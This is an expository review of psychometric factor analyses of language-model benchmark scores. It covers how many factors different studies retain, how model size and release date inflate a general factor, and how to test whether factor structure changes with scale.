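Different rules for choosing the number of factors can give different answers on the same data. In Zhu's data, parallel analysis gives one factor. So does Kaiser's rule, an older method that keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, and so does the scree test, in which the analyst plots the eigenvalues in order and looks for the point where they level off. The Bayesian information criterion, which weighs closeness of fit against the number of parameters, gives four. Zhu attributes this to the criterion's tendency to keep factors that improve the fit but explain very little.

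Kaiser's rule is especially unreliable when a table has almost as many benchmarks as models. Maimon's team used it, along with one other rule, on a table of 44 benchmarks and 60 models. Even if the benchmarks were completely unrelated, a table of that size would produce about 18 eigenvalues above 1, and the largest would be a little over 3.

Their other rule was to keep enough factors to explain 85% of the variance, which can also overcount. If four tests all correlate 0.5 with each other, a single factor accounts for the correlations, but the first two components explain only 75% of the variance, so the rule would keep three.

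Parallel analysis can err in the other direction and miss a real but modest second factor behind a very strong first one, because its random data have no large first factor to use up the variance. In Zhu's case, the first eigenvalue is 9.53 out of a total of 12, so the other eleven average only 0.22. The second is 0.91, four times that average but well below its threshold of 1.57. To pass, a second component would have to capture more than 13% of all the variance when the first leaves only about 21%.

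### The first analyses, 2023 and 2024

Burnell and colleagues published what they believed was the first study of this kind. They took scores from HELM, a large suite of language tasks, and kept 27 of 34 tasks. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances fit against the number of factors. This gave three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variance.

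The comprehension factor correlated moderately with reasoning (0.51) and language modelling (0.43). The correlation between reasoning and language modelling was 0.22, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.53. The three-factor model fitted poorly, with a fit index of 0.70 against a usual minimum of 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced largely the same groups.

The choice of models can create a factor, and the language-modelling factor is an example. Instruction-tuned models scored lower on it (a correlation of −0.50) and higher on reasoning (0.44). Instruction tuning moves a model away from simply predicting text, so mixing base and instruction-tuned models adds a contrast that would largely disappear if the sample included only one kind.

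Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general one: reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and mathematics. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible. On a fit index with the same 0.95 minimum, the one-factor model scored 0.81 and a two-factor model scored 0.87. Their final model, which had a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, scored 0.98, but only after they also allowed extra correlations between three pairs of similar tests. They made these additions after seeing the data, so the good fit is weaker evidence than if they had fixed the model in advance. The general loadings averaged 0.81, and the largest, 0.96, was for a mathematics test. Loadings on the narrower factor averaged 0.50, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the tests it covered.

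Ruan and colleagues wanted to predict how models would perform on complicated tasks from their scores on simple ones. On eight benchmarks, the first component captured nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. They interpreted the second component as reasoning, because it gives high weights to mathematics and programming, and the third as programming. Kearns summarises the method as treating the first three components as the model's capabilities. Ruan's team used such components to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent on multi-step tasks from the results of weaker models. For that purpose, a small component is worth keeping if it improves the forecast.

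### More recent analyses

Epoch AI's component analysis drew on a much wider set of 39 benchmarks, including tests of games, video and computer use. It kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance, well below the share in most other studies. All the main benchmarks had similar positive weights on it, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it works much like an average of their scores.

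The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis. It gives positive weights to benchmarks that require a model to act, such as by doing office work or using a desktop computer, and negative weights to video, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". This pattern matches Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on coding and agents, which suggests that one company's priorities can produce a component that looks like an ability. But the component could also be partly chance, because it was borderline and many of the scores in the table were estimated.

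Maimon and colleagues found the most factors. They tested 60 instruction-tuned models from 24 families on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, including general language understanding, long documents, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. When they removed 30% of the models at random, all eight factors reappeared with little change. This is only moderately reassuring, because each reduced sample still contained 42 of the original 60 models, so a chance pattern would tend to survive too. Some of the factors are also weak. The highest loading on the social and ethical judgement factor is 0.38, so it explains at most 14% of the variance in any task.

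The team also compared their factor scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores correlated 0.73 with the Arena rating, against 0.28 for an average of principal components. But a plain average of the 44 task scores correlated more strongly than either, at about 0.86. The eight factors may describe a model's strengths in useful detail, but this comparison is no reason to prefer them as an overall measure.

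*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis retained one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. Zhu's first component explained a similar share, 79.4%, but both results come from the same leaderboard, so they support each other less than they seem to.

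Zhu also tested how well the factors predict scores left out of the analysis. The procedure sets aside one benchmark and splits the 96 models into five groups. It then predicts each group's scores on that benchmark from its scores on the other eleven, using a formula fitted to the other four groups. Zhu compared predictions based on the average of each model's eleven standardized scores with predictions based on its position on three factors extracted from those scores.

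On the four benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work, the average alone explained 77.1% of the variance and the three factors explained 80.8%. Using the three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the benchmark's variance is 1. The gain grew from 0.021 with two factors to 0.059 with five. On the other eight benchmarks, it averaged 0.048. Zhu got almost the same result using one row per base model, so near-duplicate rows do not explain the gain.

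These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its weights small to avoid overfitting. A second linear method gave almost the same gain. Two methods based on decision trees reversed the result, with errors 0.23 and 0.18 higher when they used the factors. The tree methods were less accurate with either input, so the linear result deserves more weight. But the battery contains two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line, and extra factors may help predict one mainly by carrying information from the other. Zhu did not run the stricter test of hiding all four work benchmarks at once.

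In Zhu's analysis, the first of the three factors alone explained only 11% of the variance in the hidden benchmarks, far less than the plain average did. When an analysis extracts several factors, the first is therefore not necessarily a good measure of general capability.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation* also found that several dimensions predict better than one. It used an item response model, which estimates the chance of a correct answer from a language model's abilities and the question's difficulty, to predict results on 112 tasks that the tested language models had not yet attempted. The version with several abilities had an average error below 7 percentage points after only 16 questions. It still included a general ability that affects every question, alongside narrower ones.

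### Why the number of factors runs from one to eight

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Basis for the number | Number kept | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 | 82% by all three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | model fit | 1 general, 1 narrower | 65.6% by the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | variance and prediction | 3 components | nearly 80% by the first |
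| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more scores | up to 39 | parallel analysis | 1, with a borderline second | about 50% by the first |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 | at least 85% by all eight |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | parallel analysis | 1 | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | 65 | 163 | parallel analysis | up to 3 | almost 70% by the first |
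| Zhu | 96 | 12 | parallel analysis | 1 | 79.4% by the first component |

The larger batteries generally produced more factors, as expected if the extra tasks measure abilities that a short list misses. But those studies also used different models and different rules, so we cannot tell from the table how much each choice contributed. A fair comparison would apply several rules to the same scores, then repeat the analysis with different subsets of the models and benchmarks.

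The eight-factor result also conflicts with the one-factor results less than it appears to, because of a step called rotation, which re-expresses a solution with several factors along new axes without changing how well it fits. The earlier example had four invented tests in two pairs, A–B and C–D, with correlations of 0.9 within a pair and 0.3 across pairs. Before rotation, all four tests have a loading of 0.79 on the first component, which looks like a general ability, and loadings of 0.57 or −0.57 on the second. After a 45-degree rotation, A and B have loadings of 0.96 on one axis and 0.16 on the other, and C and D have the reverse. The two axes now have equal shares of 47.5%, whereas the first component had 62.5%, and the general ability is no longer visible.

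Maimon's method keeps the factors uncorrelated, so it spreads whatever all the tasks share across several factors. Zhu and Burnell's team chose a rotation that lets factors correlate. In Zhu's three-factor solution, two of the correlations between factors were 0.67 and 0.72 after an adjustment for release date, which suggests that something general still connects them. A study of whether the general factor weakens with scale should therefore report the unrotated first factor or the correlations between the rotated factors, not only the number of factors.

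The number of factors found also depends on the purpose of the test. Researchers use a retention rule to check whether another factor stands out from chance, and a predictive test to check whether it reduces errors on new scores. In a small sample, a modest second factor can fail the first test and still pass the second, as in Zhu's data. The most plausible reading of these studies is that one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models, and that the number of smaller dimensions depends on the battery and the sample.

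### One ability or many that improve together

Scores can rise together for different reasons, and a strong first factor does not distinguish between them. Epoch AI describes two extremes. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes separate work to improve, but developers fund work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

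Benchmark scores would look much the same whether models had one general ability or several separate abilities that improved together. Suppose a model's programming score is t + a and its history score is t + b, where t is the total effort its developer has put into training, and a and b are unrelated quirks. If t has a variance of 4 across models and the quirks each have a variance of 1, the two scores correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. This correlation doesn't require a common ability, because more training effort raises both scores. Zhu likewise notes that uniformly positive correlations are equally consistent with one capability and with several that improve over time.

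Some evidence favours a common ability. Training on fairly unselected web text allowed early large language models to beat specialised systems on many language tasks at once. Correlations are only slightly higher within categories than across them (0.79 against 0.68), which also fits this view, though developers who improve everything together would produce the same pattern. Other evidence favours the contingent view. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material for particular industries, which would make less sense if every skill improved automatically. Claude's relative weakness in advanced mathematics suggests that a focus on coding and agents carries over only partly to other skills, though Epoch's analyst considers this only slight evidence for the contingent view.

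Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks that their training did not cover. If the models still rank in the usual order, a common ability is more likely. But outsiders do not know what was in the training data, so they cannot be sure that a task is new to the models. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which would distort any collection of such tests.

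Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people, covering abstract patterns, spatial search and changing rules. The combined score correlated 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks, which supports the idea of a common ability. But accuracy on the picture version of the pattern test correlated only 0.09 with that average. With ten models, the 95% intervals would be about 0.50 to 0.97 and −0.57 to 0.68, so the picture result is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one. The pictures also came from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training.

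Detterman addressed the same problem in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, by suggesting that experts on human intelligence write a new set of tests for computers. Programmers could supply data and methods for an easier version of the tests, while in a harder version the computer would have to use only what it already had. Ilić and Gignac discuss this proposal because their results cannot distinguish intelligence from achievement, meaning skill that a model has acquired by training on similar material. For the same reason, they call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence.

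Training experiments would be more direct. Researchers could train copies of one base model on a single subject each, then test every copy on all the subjects. A copy trained on programming should also improve at law and history if a common ability is at work, but only at programming if the abilities are separate. The result is likely to fall between the two, because tasks can share some but not all skills, as in Thomson's theory of overlapping skills. The experiment would measure how far improvement spreads and between which subjects. A factor analysis of finished models cannot measure this, because their developers have already trained them on many subjects at once.

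Whether a capability score needs a single cause depends on what its user wants to claim. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) distinguishes two views of measurement. Most benchmark developers seem to assume the first, that a test score summarises a broad sample of the tasks that matter. On the second view, now dominant in educational and psychological testing, a score is valid only if the ability being measured causes the answers. A general capability score can be a good summary in either of Epoch's worlds, but the stronger claim that raising one ability will improve performance everywhere can be true only in the deep one.

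The reason a general factor exists also affects what a change in factor structure would mean. If the factor exists because companies try to improve every ability at once, it could weaken simply because they specialised, and strengthen again if they all went back to improving everything. Comparing models of the same size and age would remove part of their shared trend, but a richer company could still outspend its rivals on every ability.

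## Separating ability from model size and release date

Larger models beat smaller ones on almost every benchmark, and newer models beat older ones. A leaderboard that mixes sizes and release dates will therefore show strong correlations between benchmarks, even if skill at one task is only weakly related to skill at another among models of the same size and year. To find out how much of the general factor comes from this mixture, researchers remove the effect of size or release date from the scores and repeat the analysis.

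### How a mixed population produces a general factor

Suppose that size, measured as the logarithm of the parameter count, explains half the variance of each of two tests. The standardized scores are then

x₁ = √0.5 s + √0.5 u₁ and x₂ = √0.5 s + √0.5 u₂

Here s is standardized log size, and the remainders u₁ and u₂ are the parts of each score that size does not explain. All three have a variance of 1, and the remainders are uncorrelated with s. The correlation between the tests is the average of x₁ × x₂. The products of s with a remainder average zero, so the correlation is 0.5 from s × s plus 0.5 times the correlation between the remainders. If the remainders correlate 0.2, the correlation in the mixed population is 0.5 + 0.5(0.2) = 0.6.

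For four such tests, the first component would explain 70% of the variance in the mixed population but only 40% among models of one size. Even if the remainders were unrelated, the tests would still correlate at 0.5 in the mixed population, and the first component would explain 62.5% of the variance. An analyst who saw only the mixed scores would report a substantial general factor in both cases.

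If model size explains a proportion a of the variance in each of two tests, and what remains of their scores correlates at r, the pooled correlation between the tests is a + (1 − a)r. Adjusting for size solves this equation for r, giving r = (pooled correlation − a)/(1 − a).

The proportion a depends on which models the sample includes. If the analyst drops the smallest and largest models until the variance of log size halves, size contributes 0.25 to each test's variance and the remainder still contributes 0.5. The proportion a falls to one third and the pooled correlation to 0.47, although the tests and the models' abilities have not changed. Release date has the same effect as size if the sample covers several years of progress.

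In published data, model size explains much, but not all, of the general factor. Zhu reports a correlation of about 0.6 between Ilić and Gignac's general factor and parameter count. In Burnell's smaller sample, the comprehension factor correlated 0.70 with log parameter count. Squaring these correlations gives shared variance of about 36% and 49%.

### Kearns's model of size and capability

Kearns studied the effect of model size using the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of openly available models. He used the accuracy of 4,395 models, with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The creators of this benchmark selected tasks on which no language model had yet beaten the average human rater, such as detecting sarcasm or naming the shape that a piece of drawing code produces. All the questions are multiple-choice, and the leaderboard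 counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Weak models therefore cannot lose points across all subtasks by failing to answer, which removes one source of correlation between subtask scores.

Accuracy rises with size along an S-shaped curve, so Kearns fitted a logistic function to each subtask:

accuracy = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−α(log n − β)))

Here n is the parameter count, c is the accuracy expected from guessing, β is the log size at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and α sets the steepness. With four answer options, the curve starts at 25%, reaches 62.5% when log n equals β, and then approaches 100%. Size explained 52% of the variance on the best-fitting subtask and 12% on the worst.

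He then subtracted the accuracy that each curve predicted and correlated what was left. The mean rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue in his parallel analysis fell from 11.70 to 9.34, and the number of factors retained rose from five to six, though the sixth was borderline. Removing the effect of size therefore weakened the general factor by about a fifth to a quarter.

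The remaining correlation of 0.48 includes some effects of scale. Developers train models of the same size on very different amounts of text, and the leaderboard mixes models released at different times. Both differences can raise or lower a model's scores on every subtask, and subtracting the size curve does not remove these effects.

Kearns's second step was to build size into the factor model itself. In his notation, the ordinary model is B = LF + E, where B holds the scores, L the loadings, F each model's position on the factors and E the errors. His structured capabilities model replaces F:

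B = L[w log n] + E

The vector w has one coefficient for each capability, which gives how fast that capability grows with log size. Taken literally, the equation would give all models of the same size identical capabilities. Kearns therefore describes each capability as w log n plus a residual, the amount by which a model exceeds or falls short of what its size predicts. This statistical model treats size as one cause of the capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. It does not subtract the effect of size, so the capabilities still correlate with size.

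He fitted five factors with and without size, using both the raw accuracies and accuracies transformed to straighten the S-shaped curve. The transformed scores gave these results:

| Measure of fit | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 |

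Plain factor analysis does better on the first two indices, which measure how closely a model reproduces the observed correlations. The model that includes size does better on the last two, which balance the likelihood of the scores against the number of parameters. Kearns concludes that the structured model is the more parsimonious explanation.

The disagreement probably arises because the two pairs of indices measure different things. With size included, the statistical model must reproduce 19 additional correlations, one between size and each subtask, using only five additional coefficients. Its slightly worse fit suggests that size affects some subtasks in ways that the five capabilities do not capture. The AIC and BIC improve because knowing a language model's size helps predict its scores. This confirms that larger language models are more capable, but it does not show that the general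 factor is an artifact.

Kearns bases that stronger claim on how the factors divide the variance. In the plain model of raw accuracies, one factor explained 72% of the common variance, and size explained 47% of the variation in models' scores on it. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%, so he describes the dominant factor as an illusory proxy for size. However, the plain model of the transformed accuracies gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, without using size. The transformation therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size changed little. Kearns's factors can also correlate with one another, so a general ability could still be present in those correlations.

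He also tested how well the structured model predicts new scores, compared with Ruan's principal components and with size alone. He hid one subtask at a time and estimated each language model's capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted the relationship between those capabilities and the hidden scores on the 80% of language models that scored lowest on the hidden subtask, and used it to predict the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone.

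The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). A paired test, which suits the design better because both methods predict the same subtasks, gives a p-value of about 0.18. One subtask, "Temporal sequences", accounts for 70% of the total difference. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for principal components. Besides using size, the structured model also allows for measurement error and uses transformed scores. Because Kearns did not include plain factor analysis, the test cannot show whether adding size improves prediction. The large error for size alone is more informative, because it means that a model's other scores contain a lot of information that its parameter count does not.

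In the structured model, each factor starts to rise at a larger language model size than the one before, and rises more steeply. The first covers tasks such as counting objects and evaluating simple logical formulas. The second covers sarcasm, causal judgement and multi-step arguments. The third appears mostly in the largest language models and covers tasks that require tracking changes, such as following objects as people swap them.

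Tasks that models learn at different scales could measure separate abilities. But a single ability would produce a similar pattern if the tasks differed in difficulty, because models would master the easy ones first. In both cases, the correlation between an early task and a late one depends on which model sizes are in the sample. Models too small for the late task score at chance on it, so among those models, scores on the late task don't correlate with scores on other tasks.

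### The bifactor model

Hardy and colleagues analysed the same leaderboard in *AI Cartography*, using answers to individual questions from 4,287 models on six benchmarks. The benchmarks are BIG-Bench Hard and tests of expert-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), mathematics (MATH), following precise instructions (IFEval) and reasoning that combines several pieces of information (MuSR). Because both studies draw on nearly the same models, they are not independent evidence about language models in general.

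The researchers compared six possible structures. Fitting them to every question at once was impractical, so they repeatedly drew a small random set of questions from each benchmark, fitted the structures to these questions and combined the results.

| Structure | Assumption | RMSEA | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | one factor per benchmark, all uncorrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
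| Single factor | one general factor for all questions | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | a general factor that acts through the benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | one factor per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | a general factor and one factor per benchmark, all uncorrelated | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | as above, but benchmark factors may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

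The AUC is the probability that a structure rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

In a bifactor model, every question depends directly on the general factor and on the factor for its own benchmark:

y = λ_g g + λ_s s + e

Suppose every question has a loading of 0.7 on the general factor and 0.4 on its benchmark's factor. Two questions from different benchmarks share only the general factor, so their correlation is 0.7² = 0.49. Two questions from the same benchmark share both factors, so their correlation is 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65. Bardach's study of American schoolchildren used a model of this kind to separate general ability from subject-specific skills.

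Hardy and colleagues chose the bifactor model because it did well at both reproducing the correlations between benchmarks and predicting held-out answers. The correlated version reproduced the correlations slightly better but predicted held-out answers much worse, a sign of overfitting. The model with independent factors predicted almost as well as the bifactor model but had by far the worst fit, because it cannot account for correlations between benchmarks.

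This choice is weaker evidence for a general factor than it may seem. Bifactor models tend to overstate the general factor in human data, and the researchers say nobody has established whether they also do so for language models. When the researchers randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, the bifactor model's fit worsened only slightly, with RMSEA rising from 0.049 to 0.058. Much of its good fit therefore comes from its flexibility rather than from the real division into benchmarks.

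The team next divided the variance in benchmark scores among its possible sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks explained 43%. The contributor, usually the account that submitted the model, explained about 9%, more than the model's architecture (4%) and type of further training (2%) combined. About 40% was linked to model size, but this includes differences in how much size matters across benchmarks and contributors. The average effect of size explained only 13.5% of the variance, or 26% after removing differences in benchmark difficulty.

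To estimate the effect of size, the researchers modeled each bifactor ability as a function of log parameter count, type of training and contributor. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 points on its scale. This slope was very stable, with a reliability of 0.97 on an index from 0 to 1. The equivalent index for raw benchmark scores was 0.53, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because the first mainly reflects stability across samples of questions and the second stability across benchmarks, contributors and kinds of model.

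The factors specific to each benchmark had much smaller slopes:

| Benchmark | Slope of its specific factor on log size | Reliability of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 |

A negative slope here means that larger models' scores rise slightly less than the growth in the general factor would predict, not that the scores fall. Only BIG-Bench Hard and IFEval have negative slopes, and both are tiny compared with 1.05. The paper's discussion also describes a small negative relation for MuSR, but its table gives a positive slope with almost no reliability, so the data do not support a conclusion either way. The larger slope for MMLU-Pro is plausible because that benchmark requires a lot of factual knowledge, and larger models can store more facts.

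Training had a much larger effect than size on some of these specific factors. Models with a chat template, a conversation format that usually goes with instruction tuning, scored 1.82 points higher on the IFEval factor and 1.03 points lower on the MuSR factor. The IFEval effect was far more reliable than the MuSR effect (0.99 against 0.47). These comparisons are between existing models, so they do not prove that instruction tuning harms reasoning.

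Kearns treats model size as a rival explanation for the general factor, while Hardy and colleagues treat the factor as an ability that grows with size. Both studies found one broad dimension that rises with parameter count, so their data do not conflict.

### When parameter counts are secret

Both studies relied on published parameter counts, which developers of the leading commercial models rarely disclose. Estimates of the missing sizes can determine the result. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, size correlated 0.56 with the average score across 17 models, but the researchers had to estimate the sizes of the three commercial models. Among the other 14, no correlation between size and answer quality was statistically significant. With 14 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

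*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. A model cannot work out by reasoning when a little-known museum opened, so it needs parameters to store the date. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and calibrated them on 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy explained 91% of the variance in log size, but the 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in each direction, so a model estimated at 300 billion parameters might have anywhere from 100 to 900 billion. Safety training can also make a model refuse questions it could answer, which lowers its estimated size.

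Adjusting for an imprecise size estimate removes too little of the effect of size. In the earlier example, adjusting for a perfect measure of size lowers the correlation from 0.6 to 0.2. If the estimate captures only half the variance in true log size, the adjusted correlation is still 0.47. A size estimate based on factual knowledge has another problem, because it is itself a test score. Adjusting for it removes differences in factual knowledge, which are part of what the general factor is supposed to measure.

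Even a published size can be ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each piece of text, so it has a total parameter count and a smaller active count. In Li's data, the total count explained 67% of the variance in factual knowledge among these models, while the active count explained 41%. The better measure of size may be different for reasoning.

Release dates are public, so Zhu adjusted for those instead, which lowered the first factor's share by 14.9 points. Also adjusting for training compute made little further difference.

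Release date and model size are related to abilities in different ways. Li found no clear change over time in factual knowledge among models of the same size. Reasoning and instruction following have improved rapidly at a fixed size because developers have found better training methods. Adjusting only for size therefore leaves a shared time trend in reasoning benchmarks, while adjusting only for date leaves differences between small and large models of the same generation.

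*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) models scores on each benchmark as a function of log size and release date, and allows the effect of size to differ in the latest period. It estimates the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at a given size and date. That score describes what developers can achieve at that size, so a study of correlations would need to model the average score in a similar way.

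### Whether adjustment removes real ability

Among schoolchildren of all ages, vocabulary correlates with shoe size because older children know more words and have bigger feet. Adjusting for age removes this correlation because the two are otherwise unrelated. Vocabulary also correlates with arithmetic, and adjusting for age weakens that correlation too. But some of the improvement in both skills may come from a general ability that grows with age, and the adjustment removes the effect of that growth along with any coincidental correlation.

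The same objection applies to size and date. Developers build larger models because they are more capable, and newer models benefit from better data, algorithms and training. If size raises a general ability, which then raises every score, adjusting for size removes part of the ability the analyst wants to measure. Zhu accepts this point and says the adjustment is meant to find out what the benchmarks measure beyond what the release date already indicates, not to treat time as noise.

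Adjusting for model size or release date can lower the correlations between tests even when a general factor is real, so a drop cannot show that the factor is illusory. Suppose a single ability accounts for everything two tests share and explains 64% of the variance in each, while the other 36% is unique to each test. The tests then correlate at 0.64. If model size explains 31 of those 64 percentage points, removing its effect leaves 33 points of shared variance out of 69, and the correlation falls to 0.48.

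Those are the correlations that Kearns found before and after removing size. In this example, size explains 48% of the variance in the general ability, close to the 47% he reports for his dominant factor. His results are therefore compatible with one general ability that depends partly on size, and equally with size raising many separate abilities, plus some other influence that the subtasks share. To tell these apart, researchers would need evidence other than the correlations, such as experiments that train a model on one subject and test it on others.

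Adjusting for more variables makes the problem worse. Some contributors have better data and training methods than others, so adjusting for contributor can remove real differences in ability. Hardy and colleagues note that this variation is noise when comparing architectures but the main object of interest when comparing training methods. After they adjusted for size, training and contributor, their ranking by general factor correlated 0.86 with the original leaderboard, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The choice of adjustment can therefore decide which model appears best.

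Correlations adjusted for model size and release date answer a different question from unadjusted ones. A company choosing among existing models wants to know whether a high score on one benchmark predicts a high score on another, whether or not size explains the link, so it needs the unadjusted correlation. A researcher who wants to know whether a better training method improves all abilities or only a few needs the adjusted correlation, because it compares models of similar size and date.

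A study of whether the general factor weakens with scale needs both an unadjusted analysis and one that adjusts for model size and release date. The unadjusted analysis shows how strongly abilities correlate among existing models. The adjusted analysis helps show whether the factor's strength really differs between small and large models, because a group that covers a wider range of sizes or dates will have higher correlations for that reason alone. An unadjusted correlation between safety scores and capability may mean only that developers improved both over the same years. That explanation becomes less likely if the correlation persists among models of similar size and date, though the correlation could still arise because some developers invest more in both.

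## Testing whether the factor structure changes with scale

Testing for a change in factor structure requires a table of scores, a variable that orders the models by scale, and statistics to compare at different scales. A public leaderboard and free software are enough for a basic test. Interpreting the result is harder, because the general factor can appear to weaken or strengthen even when every benchmark measures it in the same way at every scale.

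### What to group the models by

| Grouping variable | Question it tests | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Do larger models have a different structure? | Developers of leading commercial models rarely publish it |
| Training compute | Does the structure change with more training of any kind? | Outsiders usually have to estimate it |
| Release date | Do newer generations have a different structure? | Newer models also differ in size, data and training methods |
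| Score on a benchmark outside the battery | Do abler models have a different structure? | The score contains error, so some models land in the wrong group |

Grouping models by parameter count can produce different groups than grouping them by training compute. A common approximation puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, and training one with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²³. Grouping by compute puts these two models together despite the tenfold difference in their parameter counts.

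Grouping models by an outside benchmark comes closest to testing Spearman's hypothesis, which concerns ability rather than size or age. Grouping them by release date tests Krakauer's claim that the general factor has weakened since 2023. Each extra grouping adds another chance of a false positive, so the analyst should choose the main grouping before computing any correlations.

### Comparing the groups

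The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Remove near-copies, keeping one row per base model where possible.
2. Use the same benchmarks for every group, and drop any on which one group scores close to the maximum or close to guessing.
3. Sort the models by the grouping variable and divide them into two or three groups with equal numbers of models.
4. Compute a correlation matrix for each group, and from it the statistics described below.
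5. Within each group, draw whole model families at random with replacement and recompute the difference between groups. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences gives a confidence interval.

Drawing whole families in the last step keeps related models together, so that ten relatives do not count as ten independent cases.

The number of models limits what the comparison can detect. For a single pair of benchmarks, detecting a fall in the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5 with 80% probability takes about 55 independent models per group, and detecting a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 takes about 300. Averaging over many pairs helps only somewhat, because the same models contribute to every pair.

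The mean correlation and the first-component share show whether the benchmarks have become less related overall. The participation ratio condenses all the eigenvalues into one number:

participation ratio = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

The participation ratio equals 1 if a single component captures all the variance, and it equals the number of tests if they are all uncorrelated. A rise therefore suggests differentiation, but the ratio can fall even when the number of factors goes up. It is 2.3 for the earlier example of four tests that all correlate 0.5, and 2.0 when the same tests split into two tightly correlated pairs. Parallel analysis in each group can detect the added factor, provided the groups contain the same number of models, because its thresholds depend on that number.

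None of these statistics can detect when tests swap loadings, so the analyst also has to compare the loadings themselves, usually with the congruence coefficient. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies each test's loading in one group by its loading in the other, adds up the products, and divides the total by the square root of the product of the two groups' sums of squared loadings. The coefficient is 1 when the loadings are identical or proportional.

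High congruence is easy to get when all the loadings are positive. Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 among small models and 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 among large ones. The order is reversed, yet the congruence is 0.96, which researchers would normally take as evidence of the same factor. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of loadings is −1, but correlation understates similarity when all the loadings are close together, as they often are on a general factor. *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor* makes this point about research on mental illness. Reporting the loadings themselves, with their confidence intervals, is safer than relying on either number.

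### Range restriction

Even a careful comparison of this kind can produce a large false effect if one group covers a narrower range of ability. Suppose four tests each have a loading of 0.9 on a general factor with a variance of 1. Any two tests correlate at 0.9² = 0.81, and the remaining 0.19 of each test's variance is unique to it. Suppose one group includes only models in a band of ability where the general factor has a quarter of its original variance. Scores still rise by 0.9 for each unit of ability, so the covariance between two tests is 0.81 × 0.25 = 0.203. Each test's variance is 0.203 + 0.19 = 0.393, so the correlation falls to 0.203/0.393, or 0.52.

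| | All models | Narrow band |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the general factor | 1 | 0.25 |
| Rise in score per unit of ability | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Unique variance | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Correlation between tests | 0.81 | 0.52 |
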